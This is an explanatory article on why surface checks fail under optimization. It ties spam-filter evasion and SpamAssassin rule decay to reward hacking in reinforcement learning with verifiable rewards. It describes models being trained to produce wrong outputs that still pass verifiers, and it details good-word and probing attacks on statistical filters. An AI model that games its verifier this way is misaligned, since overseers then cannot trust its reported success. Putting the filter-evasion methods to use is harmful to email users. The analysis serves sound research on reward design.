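# Why surface checks on text fail under optimization: lessons from spam filters and blocklists for reinforcement learning rewards

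## Surface checks and what it means to optimize against them

A surface check is a program that accepts or rejects a text by its words, characters, length or format, without testing whether the text has the quality that matters. Email providers have used such programs against spam since the 1990s, and social networks use lists of banned words to keep some posts from appearing. Developers of language models now use similar programs to score each text a model writes, and a training procedure then changes the model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. In each setting, the program checks features that are easy to change. Once passing is rewarded, people and models start to change those features in their texts, and the texts that pass may no longer have the quality the designer wanted, even though the program has not changed.

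### The basic terms

A verifier is any program or model that accepts, rejects or scores an output. A sign-up form that refuses weak passwords is a verifier, and it is also a surface check if it decides from character types alone, for example by requiring a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. The site's owner wants a password that is hard to guess. *Strength of Passwords*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that someone who would have picked "password" is likely to pick "Password1!" under such rules. The form accepts it, but an attacker who starts with predictable passwords will still try it early.

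"Password1!" is a false accept, an output that the verifier accepts even though it lacks the desired quality. A false reject is a good output that the verifier rejects. NIST notes that many services reject passwords containing spaces, and so exclude long phrases that would be hard to guess. For a spam filter, a false accept is spam that gets delivered, and a false reject is legitimate mail that never arrives.

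A policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For example, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word might give "tomorrow" a probability of 30% and "soon" 25% after "see you", and further training changes those probabilities.

The training reward is the score that a model is trained to increase. The true reward is the score the same output would get if the intended quality were measured exactly. If a teacher marks essays by length, that mark is the training reward, and the mark a careful reading would give is the true reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls these the "verifier reward" and the "oracle reward". Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

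### Why a word stops predicting quality

In early 2024, the word "delve" in a scientific abstract was fair evidence that ChatGPT had helped to write it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in about 1.29 million abstracts posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and a few similar words became much more common after ChatGPT's release. Researchers identified them as signs of ChatGPT use in March and April 2024, and their frequency began to fall in April. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which is too ordinary to arouse much suspicion, kept becoming more common.

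Another team attributed the fall to GPT-4o, a new OpenAI model released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta answer that a new model would have produced a later drop. They think authors kept using language models but removed the notorious words. They infer this from word counts, since nobody observed the authors at work. The inference is plausible because the words are easy to avoid. When Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid four of them, those words became rarer in its output, though they did not vanish.

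Authors had a reason to drop "delve". A reward gives them a reason to add a word, which also makes the word less useful as evidence. Suppose good explanations contain "because" more often than bad ones. The pattern holds as long as people write "because" when they have a cause to state. If they are rewarded for using the word, those with no cause to state will use it too, since adding a word is easier than working out an explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with length. Informative answers may tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

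Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 statement that a pattern seen in statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

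*Embedded Agency* also lists four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018. Applied to "because", they look like this:

- **Regressional.** The match between word and quality was never perfect, so a selection of the top scorers includes some bad explanations that happen to contain the word.
- **Extremal.** Hard selection produces texts unlike any in which the pattern held, such as a paragraph with forty uses of "because".
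- **Causal.** The word and the quality have a common source in the writer's reasoning, and inserting the word does nothing to the reasoning.
- **Adversarial.** Someone knows about the check and writes to beat it.

Only the adversarial mechanism needs anyone with a plan, which matters for what follows, because a training procedure has none.

### How verifiable rewards change a model

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its score as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a checking function, for instance one that compares a final answer with the known result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, details a widely copied version, Group Relative Policy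 Optimization (GRPO).

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes several outputs for the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. **Score.** The verifier gives each output a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. **Compare.** The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 outputs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets +1.73 and each fail gets −0.58.
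4. **Update.** The procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with positive numbers become more likely and outputs with negative numbers less likely. A limit on the size of each update, and a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model, keep the changes gradual.

If all 16 outputs pass or all fail, the comparison gives each one a zero, and the question contributes nothing to training. DeepSeek used 32 questions per update and ran 10,400 updates to train its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for a total of about 5.3 million scored outputs. This training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

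DeepSeek's rewards included surface checks as well as a test of correctness. One gave credit for placing the reasoning between the prescribed tags. Another measured the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. DeepSeek added it for the later model DeepSeek-R1 because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. A page of fluent but irrelevant text in the target language would get full marks on the language check, though on mathematics and code the accuracy reward discourages such output.

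The four steps don't take into account why an output passed, so a correct answer and a false accept in the same group both get +1.73, and both become more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, states that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. For false accepts to be reinforced, the model only has to produce one by accident now and then. It doesn't need to represent the verifier or intend to deceive it.

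Such accidents are common in code. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks that had about three tests each, then checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of tests. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger set rejected, an audit confirmed real bugs in just under half. Most of the other rejections came from faults in the tests or could not be attributed to the code. The buggy programs looked like honest attempts, and the models had produced the same wrong outputs before training.

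### An accurate verifier and a bad result

Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are correct and 80% are wrong, and a verifier accepts every correct output and 1.25% of the wrong ones. It then rejects 79% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 1%. Its verdict on a randomly chosen output is right 99% of the time, and most engineers would be content with that.

Of every 21 outputs the verifier accepts, 20 are correct and one is a false accept, so 4.8% of accepted outputs are errors. That is nearly four times 1.25%, even before any training, because the two figures have different denominators.

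Training can do more than filter outputs, because it also changes how likely the model is to produce them. The odds of a false accept against a correct output start at 1 to 20. If false accepts are easier to produce than correct answers, updates may raise their probability faster. If the odds grow by a factor of 20, they reach 1 to 1, and half of the accepted outputs are wrong. At a factor of 380, they reach 19 to 1, and 95% are wrong. If each update raised the odds by 1%, this growth would take only about 300 and 600 updates, respectively. Real training doesn't always behave this way, and Zhang saw no growth in the share of false accepts over 400 updates.

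Suppose further that training lifts the acceptance rate from 21% to 90%. The table follows the same verifier, unchanged, through the three cases.

| | Training reward | True reward | Errors among accepted outputs | Wrong outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.21 | 0.20 | 4.8% | 1.25% |
| After, odds unchanged | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4.8% | 30% |
| After, odds × 20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 50% | 82% |
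| After, odds × 380 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 95% | 90% |

With the odds at 380 times their starting value, the policy is worse at the task than before training, yet its training reward is as good as in the case where nearly everything went right. Even where training succeeded, the verifier now passes 30% of wrong outputs (last column), because training has removed most of the errors it could catch. The 1.25% figure depended on both the verifier and the mix of wrong outputs it was checking, and training changed that mix.

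Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, deliberately created an extreme case. Their verifier checked only the last two digits of an answer, and they started with a small model that they had taught to make errors the verifier would accept. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test questions, but only 2.2% of all outputs were correct. They also proved that a monitor that reads only the questions, outputs and verdicts cannot tell whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong, because the record looks the same in both cases. More logging therefore does not help unless somebody also checks some accepted outputs by other means.

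Accuracy on a fixed sample therefore does not show how a verifier will behave after optimization. Yet almost all the error rates in the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed come from fixed samples. In one exception, outside reinforcement learning, a verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, adds that a correction made once stops holding after the next round of training, because the new policy again moves towards whatever the verifier gets wrong. It proposes giving the outputs that the training verifier passed to a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained on, and reporting the fraction that the panel rejects. The panel can make mistakes of its own, but the policy has had no chance to learn to exploit them.

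### Guessing, probing and training

Optimization pressure is how strongly and how often outputs get selected or changed because they score well on a verifier. An evader is a person or group that changes a text so that it passes the verifier but keeps its purpose. How much pressure an evader can apply depends on what the verifier returns.

The weakest kind of optimization is blind guessing, in which the evader alters the text but never learns the verdict. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes spammers who misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones guessed from a reference vocabulary. The results depend on how good the guess is. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that random words didn't help spammers against one common type of statistical filter, and even improved its accuracy, while words typical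 of legitimate mail got spam through. Lowd and Meek tested informed guessing in 2005 and found that it could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters.

Probing with feedback means sending variants and watching which ones pass. Virus Bulletin reports that these attacks were very effective in Lowd and Meek's tests. The attacker does not need the filter's code. Biggio and Roli explain that, with enough verdicts, an attacker can train a substitute that imitates the filter, search it for promising variants, and send only those. They also warn that a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary data may be weaker under attack, and they recommend measuring accuracy as attacks get stronger.

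Training on the score itself requires no person to interpret the verdicts or guess which features the verifier uses. Each verdict changes the model that writes the next output, and the process can run through millions of verdicts, as DeepSeek's did. If a feature raises the score and the policy produces it even occasionally, comparing outputs within each group reinforces it.

Evaders must also keep their content working, a constraint that a policy in training does not have. Malware must still run after its author has disguised it, which Biggio and Roli treat as a limit on what an attacker can change, and spam must still put its offer in front of a reader. A policy has no message to deliver, so if an empty or meaningless output passes, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages it, and that penalty does not measure the output's quality. A filter that worked because evasion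 ruined the spammer's message would therefore lose that protection as a reward function, unless another part of the reward measured quality.

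## SpamAssassin's rules against twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin is a free, open-source spam filter that volunteers have developed since 2001. Anyone, including spammers, can read its rules, and anyone can run an old release on new mail. Researchers have used this access to study how long published surface checks keep working against spammers who try to evade them.

### How the filter scores a message

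SpamAssassin applies several hundred rules to each message. As Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) explain in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, the rules are usually regular expressions, patterns that each describe a set of character strings. The filter checks them against the message's body and its headers, which contain the sender, the subject and technical details. Each rule has a score, and the filter labels the message spam if the scores of the matching rules add up to more than a threshold, usually 5.0.

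Apache SpamAssassin's file of drug rules, *20 drugs*, still includes the pattern `V(?:agira|igara|iaggra|iaegra)`, which matches the misspellings "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". A broader pattern in the same file allows digits, symbols and punctuation in place of letters, so it catches "V1@gra". Neither pattern matches "Viagrra". Broader patterns catch more variants, but they also match legitimate words. According to comments in the file, the pattern for Cialis needs exceptions for "specialist" and the French "spécialisé", and the developers switched off a pattern for a spaced-out "valium" because it matched "visa" and random Finnish words.

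A forum user, CharlieBrady (2006), posted a complete score list in *Getting rid of "Via gra" & "c alis"*, a discussion of how to block drug spam. SpamAssassin had tagged the forum's own email about a new message in that discussion:

| What the rule matched | Score |
|---|---|
| Sender line without a real name | 0.2 |
| "Viagra" with a gap, in the subject | 1.8 |
| Attempt to disguise "viagra", in the body | 3.2 |
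| Any reference to an erectile drug | 0.0 |
| Disguised reference to an erectile drug | 0.8 |
| **Sum** | **6.0** |

The email was legitimate, so this is a false reject. Once the developers have a pattern for a disguise, using that disguise raises an email's score. Disguised spellings account for 5.8 of the 6.0 points here, and the reference to the drug adds no points by itself. Similarly, an example in Apache SpamAssassin's documentation, *The ReplaceTags Plugin*, gives a disguised "viagra" 3 points and the plain word 1.5. Few honest writers disguise the word, so a known misspelling is better evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

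### Six releases, one archive

Guerra and colleagues took six SpamAssassin releases dated from 2002 to 2009 and ran each on 2,223,353 spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter collects using bait addresses he plants for spammers to find. The researchers tested only the content rules, which are just part of the filter. They disabled sender blacklists and other outside lookups because they could not recover what those lists had contained years earlier. By 2007, as the developer Justin Mason wrote in *SpamAssassin 3.2.0!*, simple patterns on body text had long since stopped making up most of the ruleset, and many rules looked at headers, links or network information.

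The table gives the study's count of rules. Apache SpamAssassin's own dates, which come from its *Partial Release History* and the announcements on its home page, are three to seven months later than the study's.

| Release | New rules | Dropped rules | Total | Date in the study | Project's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | 655 | – | 655 | October 2002 | – |
| 2.6.4 | 283 | 347 | 591 | July 2003 | – |
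| 3.0.0 | 187 | 315 | 463 | June 2004 | 22 September 2004 |
| 3.1.0 | 159 | 122 | 500 | June 2005 | 14 September 2005 |
| 3.2.0 | 367 | 231 | 636 | January 2007 | 2 May 2007 |
| 3.3.0 | 92 | 253 | 475 | June 2009 | 27 January 2010 |

Each release dropped between 26% and 53% of the previous release's rules. Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that rules go out of date, but some rules were removed for other reasons, such as the "valium" pattern that matched Finnish text.

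Guerra and colleagues measured effectiveness in two ways. First, they counted how many of the rules introduced by each release matched an average spam message from each year. That number peaked around the year the release came out and then fell, except for 3.3.0, which was too new to judge. Second, they identified the best release for each message, the one with the most matching rules, old and new. On this measure, every release after the first did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0 was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 and for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They conclude that developers build a release from the spam they have seen, and that spammers start to abandon the detected tactics once it is out.

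The fall from 65% to 30% is a fall in rank against five other releases, and a release can lose first place and still recognise the message as spam. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases gave them more than 5.0 points. When the groups are weighted by size, release 3.2.0 recognised about 80% of the whole archive from content alone, against about 30% for the release from 2002. One group, 36% of all messages, evaded the first three releases almost completely, while 3.2.0 and 3.3.0 caught at least 99% of it. Messages of that kind still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the study, some three years after 3.2.0 began detecting them.

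Most of the spam that 3.2.0 missed was of other kinds. It caught practically none of a group that stayed below 10% of the yearly volume until 2007 and then grew until the developers wrote rules against it for 3.3.0. Much of the decay of an old ruleset in this archive therefore came from new kinds of spam arriving while the old kinds continued. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old bulk-mail software and so never learned of newer techniques.

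### Extinction and coexistence

Pu and Webb had studied the same archive in 2006 with a single release, 3.1.0, tracking how often each rule matched from month to month. They described two main patterns in the use of individual techniques. In extinction, a technique declines to zero or near zero during the study. In coexistence, spammers keep using it until the end of the study even though filters detect it.

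Guerra and colleagues' example of a declining technique is HTML obfuscation, in which a spammer breaks up a suspicious word with formatting code that the reader never sees. It rose in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. In contrast, they found that the use of subject-line characters forbidden by the email standard dipped after release 2.6.4 began to detect it, but then grew. This technique appeared in about 1% of spam before the rule and about 5% after it, and declined only after 2008.

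Guerra and colleagues extended the comparison to all the rules and listed the ten clearest cases of techniques that declined and the ten clearest of techniques that persisted or grew. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and a malformed message number that imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% to 1%. Five of the ten techniques that persisted or grew involve how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one, for example by giving only a numeric address. Spammers were moving to networks of hijacked computers in those years, which may explain the growth better than the idea that they didn't care about SpamAssassin.

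Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages that reached two South African mail systems between 2003 and 2007. Pu and Webb had not published how they sorted rules into patterns, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own procedure. It gives each rule points for every month it matched a message, with recent months weighted more heavily, and excludes a rule from the coexistence group if it matched nothing in the final month. Rules with large swings count as "complex".

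| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 64 rules (13%) | 197 rules (31%) |
| Extinction | 236 rules (48%) | 316 rules (51%) |
| Complex | 195 rules (39%) | 111 rules (18%) |

The shares for extinction agree well, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Under Irwin and Friedman's definition, a rule that hardly ever matched anything also counts as extinct. Their collection was also much smaller, with 3,385 messages a month against Pu and Webb's 38,889. A technique that appears steadily in one spam message out of 10,000 would turn up about four times a month in the larger collection but about once every three months in the smaller one, so it could easily be missing from the smaller collection's last month by chance. Irwin and Friedman call the comparison severely limited. They also found that an average spam message matched nearly nine rules,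 so a spammer who evades one rule may still score above the threshold.

### A public rule that lasted

If spammers read the rules and adapt, a rule should start to fail soon after it becomes public. Mason tested this on one rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). The rule looked for a particular format of MIME boundary, the string of characters that mail software generates to separate the parts of a message. It matched 17.46% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail.

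A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it entered the public code the next day. It reached ordinary users with release 3.0.0 in September. Mason plotted its matches from January 2004 to May 2005. During the four months when anyone could read the rule but no release contained it, its effectiveness stayed about the same. It declined very slowly after the release, and in May 2005 the rule still matched a good portion of spam.

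Mason guessed that the rule lasted for two reasons. Many spammers used pirated mailing software and could not get updates, and spammers may have cared less about getting past SpamAssassin than about reaching the customers of AOL, then a very large internet provider. The second reason may have become weaker later, since hundreds of thousands of organizations used SpamAssassin by 2010, according to the Apache Software Foundation (2010). Mason chose this rule to show that some very successful rules can last, so it does not show how the average rule fared.

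Another developer, Loren Wilton, reported the opposite experience in the discussion of secrecy in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*. Wilton wrote that when somebody posted the text of a rule on the users' mailing list, the rule lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and was virtually useless within a week. Wilton found it strange that this did not happen to rules that were merely available for download, but gave no counts. Perhaps people who would never search the code for a rule notice it when it is posted. Or people may have posted rules against whatever campaign was flooding them that day, and the campaign would have ended within the week anyway.

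Keeping the rules secret would not have solved the problem. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes how spammers began adding random text, unique to each copy, soon after the release of a free system that recognised bulk mail by shared fingerprints. The developers assumed the text was meant to defeat this system and others like it, but they later read in a spam program's documentation that the target was AOL's secret version of the same idea. The spammers had apparently worked out AOL's method by probing it and observing the results, possibly through test accounts of their own.

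### Reaction or turnover?

The AOL case is direct evidence that some spammers changed their messages to beat a filter, because the maker of the software wrote down the reason. The yearly curves from Guerra and colleagues are much harder to interpret, because they would fall after a release even if no spammer knew about SpamAssassin.

Developers write a rule when a spam technique is common, and a technique picked at its height will usually be rarer a year later. The project also optimises the bundled rules at release time, so their scores fit the spam of that moment better than later spam. This process alone would produce a peak in the year before release.

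The dates are also hard to explain by reaction alone. Release 3.2.0 came out on 2 May 2007, a third of the way through the year. If it was still best for 65% of spam until that day, and spam arrived evenly over the year, its share over the remaining eight months must have averaged under 13% to bring the 2007 figure below 30%. Such an abrupt drop is hard to reconcile with the slow decline of Mason's rule. HTML obfuscation also began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's first rules against it came out in release 3.0.0 in September 2004. Guerra and colleagues cite those rules in explaining the decline as a response to detection, but spammers may have been reacting to other filters that caught the technique earlier.

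The archive itself also changed between 2006 and 2007. According to Guenter's notes to *SPAM Archive*, one of the traps was a wildcard, an address that accepts mail for any name at a domain. It received more and more spam during 2006, all of it duplicates of messages that also arrived elsewhere, and Guenter then switched it off. The duplicates gave extra weight to whichever campaigns hit that trap. Guerra and colleagues noticed that the spam of 2006 had peculiarities that soon disappeared, and they attribute the disappearance to release 3.2.0. The loss of the wildcard trap could have caused part of it.

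Spam also changed a great deal for ordinary commercial reasons. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) followed the same archive up to 2013. The leading topic shifted from business news to software and eventually to fake account notices, with adult products and free offers among the topics in between. A rule about pills matches less spam once spammers sell something else, regardless of what filters do. The share of messages with HTML pages also rose and fell several times, with peaks in 2003, 2007 and 2009.

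Some studies found that spam changed little. Sullivan ran SpamAssassin's rules on 2,500 messages in 2004 and, according to Guerra and colleagues, called the volatility of spam a myth. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Bhuthegowda (2018) tested filters that learn a weight for each word, training each filter on a single year of Guenter's archive. The filter trained on spam from 2000 failed quickly on later years, but those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate on nearly all other years. Bhuthegowda used the same set of old Enron emails as legitimate mail throughout, and names such as "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimacy. The filters may partly have learned to recognise Enron's emails, which would make them look more durable than they were.

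A proper test would compare techniques that were equally common at the same time, some with a new rule against them and some without. None of these studies did this. Mason's graph comes closest, because it separates the months when spammers could read the rule but it wasn't yet blocking mail from the months when it was. The decline came in the second period, which is consistent with spammers reacting once their mail stopped arriving. But the graph covers only one rule, and a gradual change of software would look much the same.

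### What sets the speed

The cases differ most clearly in who has to act before the text changes. A spammer can respell a drug name in a minute, but the format of a MIME boundary comes from the mailing program, which most spammers did not write. The program's author has to notice the problem and release a new version, which spammers then have to install. According to Apache SpamAssassin, this delay is several months, and many spammers run old versions for years. A rule lasts longer when it matches something the sender cannot easily change, even something as superficial as a string of digits.

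Evading a rule takes motive as much as ability. A spammer has no reason to change a feature until a filter that protects enough readers blocks mail because of it, and the spammer also needs some way to find out which feature triggered the block. Some senders never try to evade filters. SpamAssassin's rule for the words "My Wife, Jody", from a 1990s chain letter, kept matching new mail for many years because people who forward such letters copy them word for word.

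The developers responded to the decay by releasing new rules sooner. In Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin Rules Project*, they complained that new rules had to wait for the next release and lost their effectiveness too quickly, and they planned a separate channel for updates. An automatic process generated a later set of rules, described in Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset*, directly from trap mail and updated it every four hours. The project has since retired that set.

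Reinforcement learning removes most of the delays that kept the MIME rule working, because each update directly changes the model that writes the text, rather than going through a software vendor. We therefore can't use the roughly one year that the rule worked against spammers with pirated software to estimate how long it would work as part of a reward.

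## Statistical spam filters, added words and hidden text

SpamAssassin's developers had to notice a spam technique before they could write a rule against it. Statistical filters don't require this. A statistical filter counts how often each word occurs in messages that people have labelled as spam and in those labelled as legitimate, then uses the counts to score new mail. It is still a surface check, because it judges a message by the words it contains, and adding a word is even easier than disguising one.

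### How word counts become a score

Naive Bayes was the most popular statistical spam filter when Lowd and Meek studied it in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). It estimates the odds that a message is spam. The starting odds are the ratio of spam to legitimate mail overall. Each word then multiplies the odds by the share of spam that contains it, divided by the share of legitimate mail that contains it. This multiplication is only correct if words occur independently of one another within each group. That assumption is the "naive" part, since "interest" and "rate", for example, tend to appear together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

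log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The logarithm for each word is its weight. It is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. Researchers call words with negative weights good words. The filter blocks a message when the sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero. Suppose also that the filter uses base-2 logarithms and blocks any message scoring above 2, which means the odds that the message is spam are more than 4 to 1.

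| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 8% | 1% | 8 | +3 |
| winner | 4% | 1% | 4 | +2 |
| attached | 1% | 8% | 1/8 | −3 |
| Thursday | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | −2 |

An offer containing "refinance" and "winner" scores 5, or odds of 32 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "attached" and "Thursday", the score falls to 0, the odds are even, and the message gets through with the offer unchanged. The sum doesn't depend on whether the words make sense together, so "Thursday" lowers the score even if it stands alone below the advertisement.

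### The more accurate filter was easier to probe

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. They tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of that May. The filters used just under 290,000 features, including every word that appeared often enough in a subject line or body. Both filters add up weights in the same way, but maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible.

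They set each filter's threshold to block 10% of legitimate mail. Part of this high rate came from users who had labelled messages wrongly, and the filters were easier to evade at 5%. At 10%, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

The maximum entropy filter also had more extreme weights than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that a total of −1 would get the median blocked spam message past the filter. On this scale, the strongest good feature had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, nearly two thirds of the total needed.

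The next table gives their estimates of how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. For the two kinds of guessed word list that worked, it shows the best result against each filter.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | backfired | backfired |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
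| Good words found with about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Strongest good words, found with more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to spam backfired because most email was already spam, and much of that spam contained random words. A word picked at random from the dictionary was therefore more typical of spam than of legitimate mail.

The maximum entropy filter was slightly stronger than naive Bayes against a spammer who could only guess which words to add, but much weaker against one who could send test messages. It had a small number of very strong good words, which a spammer is unlikely to guess but can find by testing. An engineer who compared the two filters on ordinary mail would have picked the maximum entropy filter, which spammers could get past with only nine extra words. Lowd and Meek tried to repair it by penalising large weights more heavily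 during training. Spammers then needed 60% to 100% more words, though still fewer than against naive Bayes, and a stronger penalty would have reduced accuracy on ordinary mail.

Later, more complex classifiers have had similar trouble. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites an attack called DeepWordBug, which lowered the accuracy of deep-learning classifiers on a collection of Enron emails from 99% to 40% by making small changes to the characters in the text.

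### Why a yes or no reveals the weights

The spammer in these tests never learned a score, only whether each message passed. That is enough to find good words, meaning those with negative weights, because the filter compares a sum with a fixed threshold. If two messages differ by one word and the filter blocks only one of them, both usually score close to the threshold. If adding another word then gets the blocked message delivered, that word must have a negative weight. Comparing it in the same way with words that have positive weights shows roughly how large its weight is. Because each word contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it, a good word found with one message also lowers the score of any other message.

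Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, proved a general version of this for filters that add up word weights. If all word changes are equally difficult for the spammer, they can use the filter's yes-or-no answers to find a version that passes with fewer than twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. In the proof, the spammer starts with a version that already passes, drops any unnecessary changes, and replaces two changes with one wherever a stronger word allows it. When no such improvement is left, no single change can replace any two of the remaining ones, so no passing version has half as many changes or fewer.

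Real spammers need a way to learn which messages get past the filter. Virus Bulletin describes a test in which John Graham-Cumming, the developer of a naive Bayes filter, sent 10,000 messages with random words to one user. Each contained a remote image that signaled to him if the message was delivered. With this feedback, he eventually found a small set of words that got messages through. Without it, only 0.04% of the messages with random words got through. An email program that blocks remote images cuts off this feedback.

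The number of test messages worth sending also depends on how many people share a filter. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million messages delivered, whereas even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian filtering, had argued in 2002 that the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail are the names of a person's friends and the terms of their work, which differ for every recipient. His argument applies to a filter trained on one person's mail, but Lowd and Meek's filters, like those of a large email provider, used the same weights for everybody.

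Reinforcement learning has neither protection. Training can't hide the reward function's scores from the policy, because it uses those scores to update the policy, and everything the policy learns about one verifier helps it earn reward on every later output.

### Retraining, splitting and anticipating

Lowd and Meek considered searching messages for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can put the same words into plausible paragraphs. They also considered having the filter give inconsistent verdicts, but a spammer can send more test messages and average the results. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective.

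"Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters" (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested two filters on spam padded with up to 100 words from lists of 1,000 "good" words, which are words typical of legitimate email. When the words came from the most effective list, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After both filters were retrained on a separate set of messages that included padded spam, they blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked unpadded spam.

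However, the padding in the retraining set came from the same lists as the padding in the test, and the simulated spammer never probed the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, reached a similar result and stress the same limit. Retraining worked in their tests because the same good words reappeared, and real spammers may not reuse them.

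Jorgensen and colleagues designed a filter meant to catch padded spam without having seen the padding before. The filter divides each message into parts, scores them separately, and blocks the message if any part looks like spam. They split 36,674 messages into batches in order of arrival, training on each batch and testing on the next. In the test batches they added 500 good words to half of the spam, and they set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

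| Filter | Spam caught, no padding | Spam caught, half of it padded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message split into upper and lower half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words split into spam-like, neutral and legitimate | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Splitting each message down the middle helped as long as the padding stayed in one half. When the researchers scattered the good words through the text, the share of spam caught fell to 50.6%. Half of the spam was unpadded, so this is about what one would expect if almost every padded message got through. Splitting by type of word worked much better, because good words go into the legitimate group wherever they appear, and there they can't cancel out the spam-like group.

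In a further test, a filter that used only spam-like words was immune to padding, but it caught at most 76% of spam. Good words help a filter recognize ordinary mail, so designers have a reason to use them, but doing so gives spammers something to imitate. When Jorgensen and colleagues added every good word that the filters used to all of the spam, the best split filter caught 74% of it, and more than a fifth of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Logistic regression caught 6%. They considered all the filters defeated in practice, though they thought it unrealistic for a spammer to know every good word the filters used.

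They also tested a filter that compares how well a message compresses alongside known spam and known legitimate mail. It seemed to resist padding better than the ordinary filters, partly because its default setting ignored everything after the first 2,500 bytes of a message, and the padding came at the end. With a limit of 10,000 bytes, the share of spam it caught fell to 63%.

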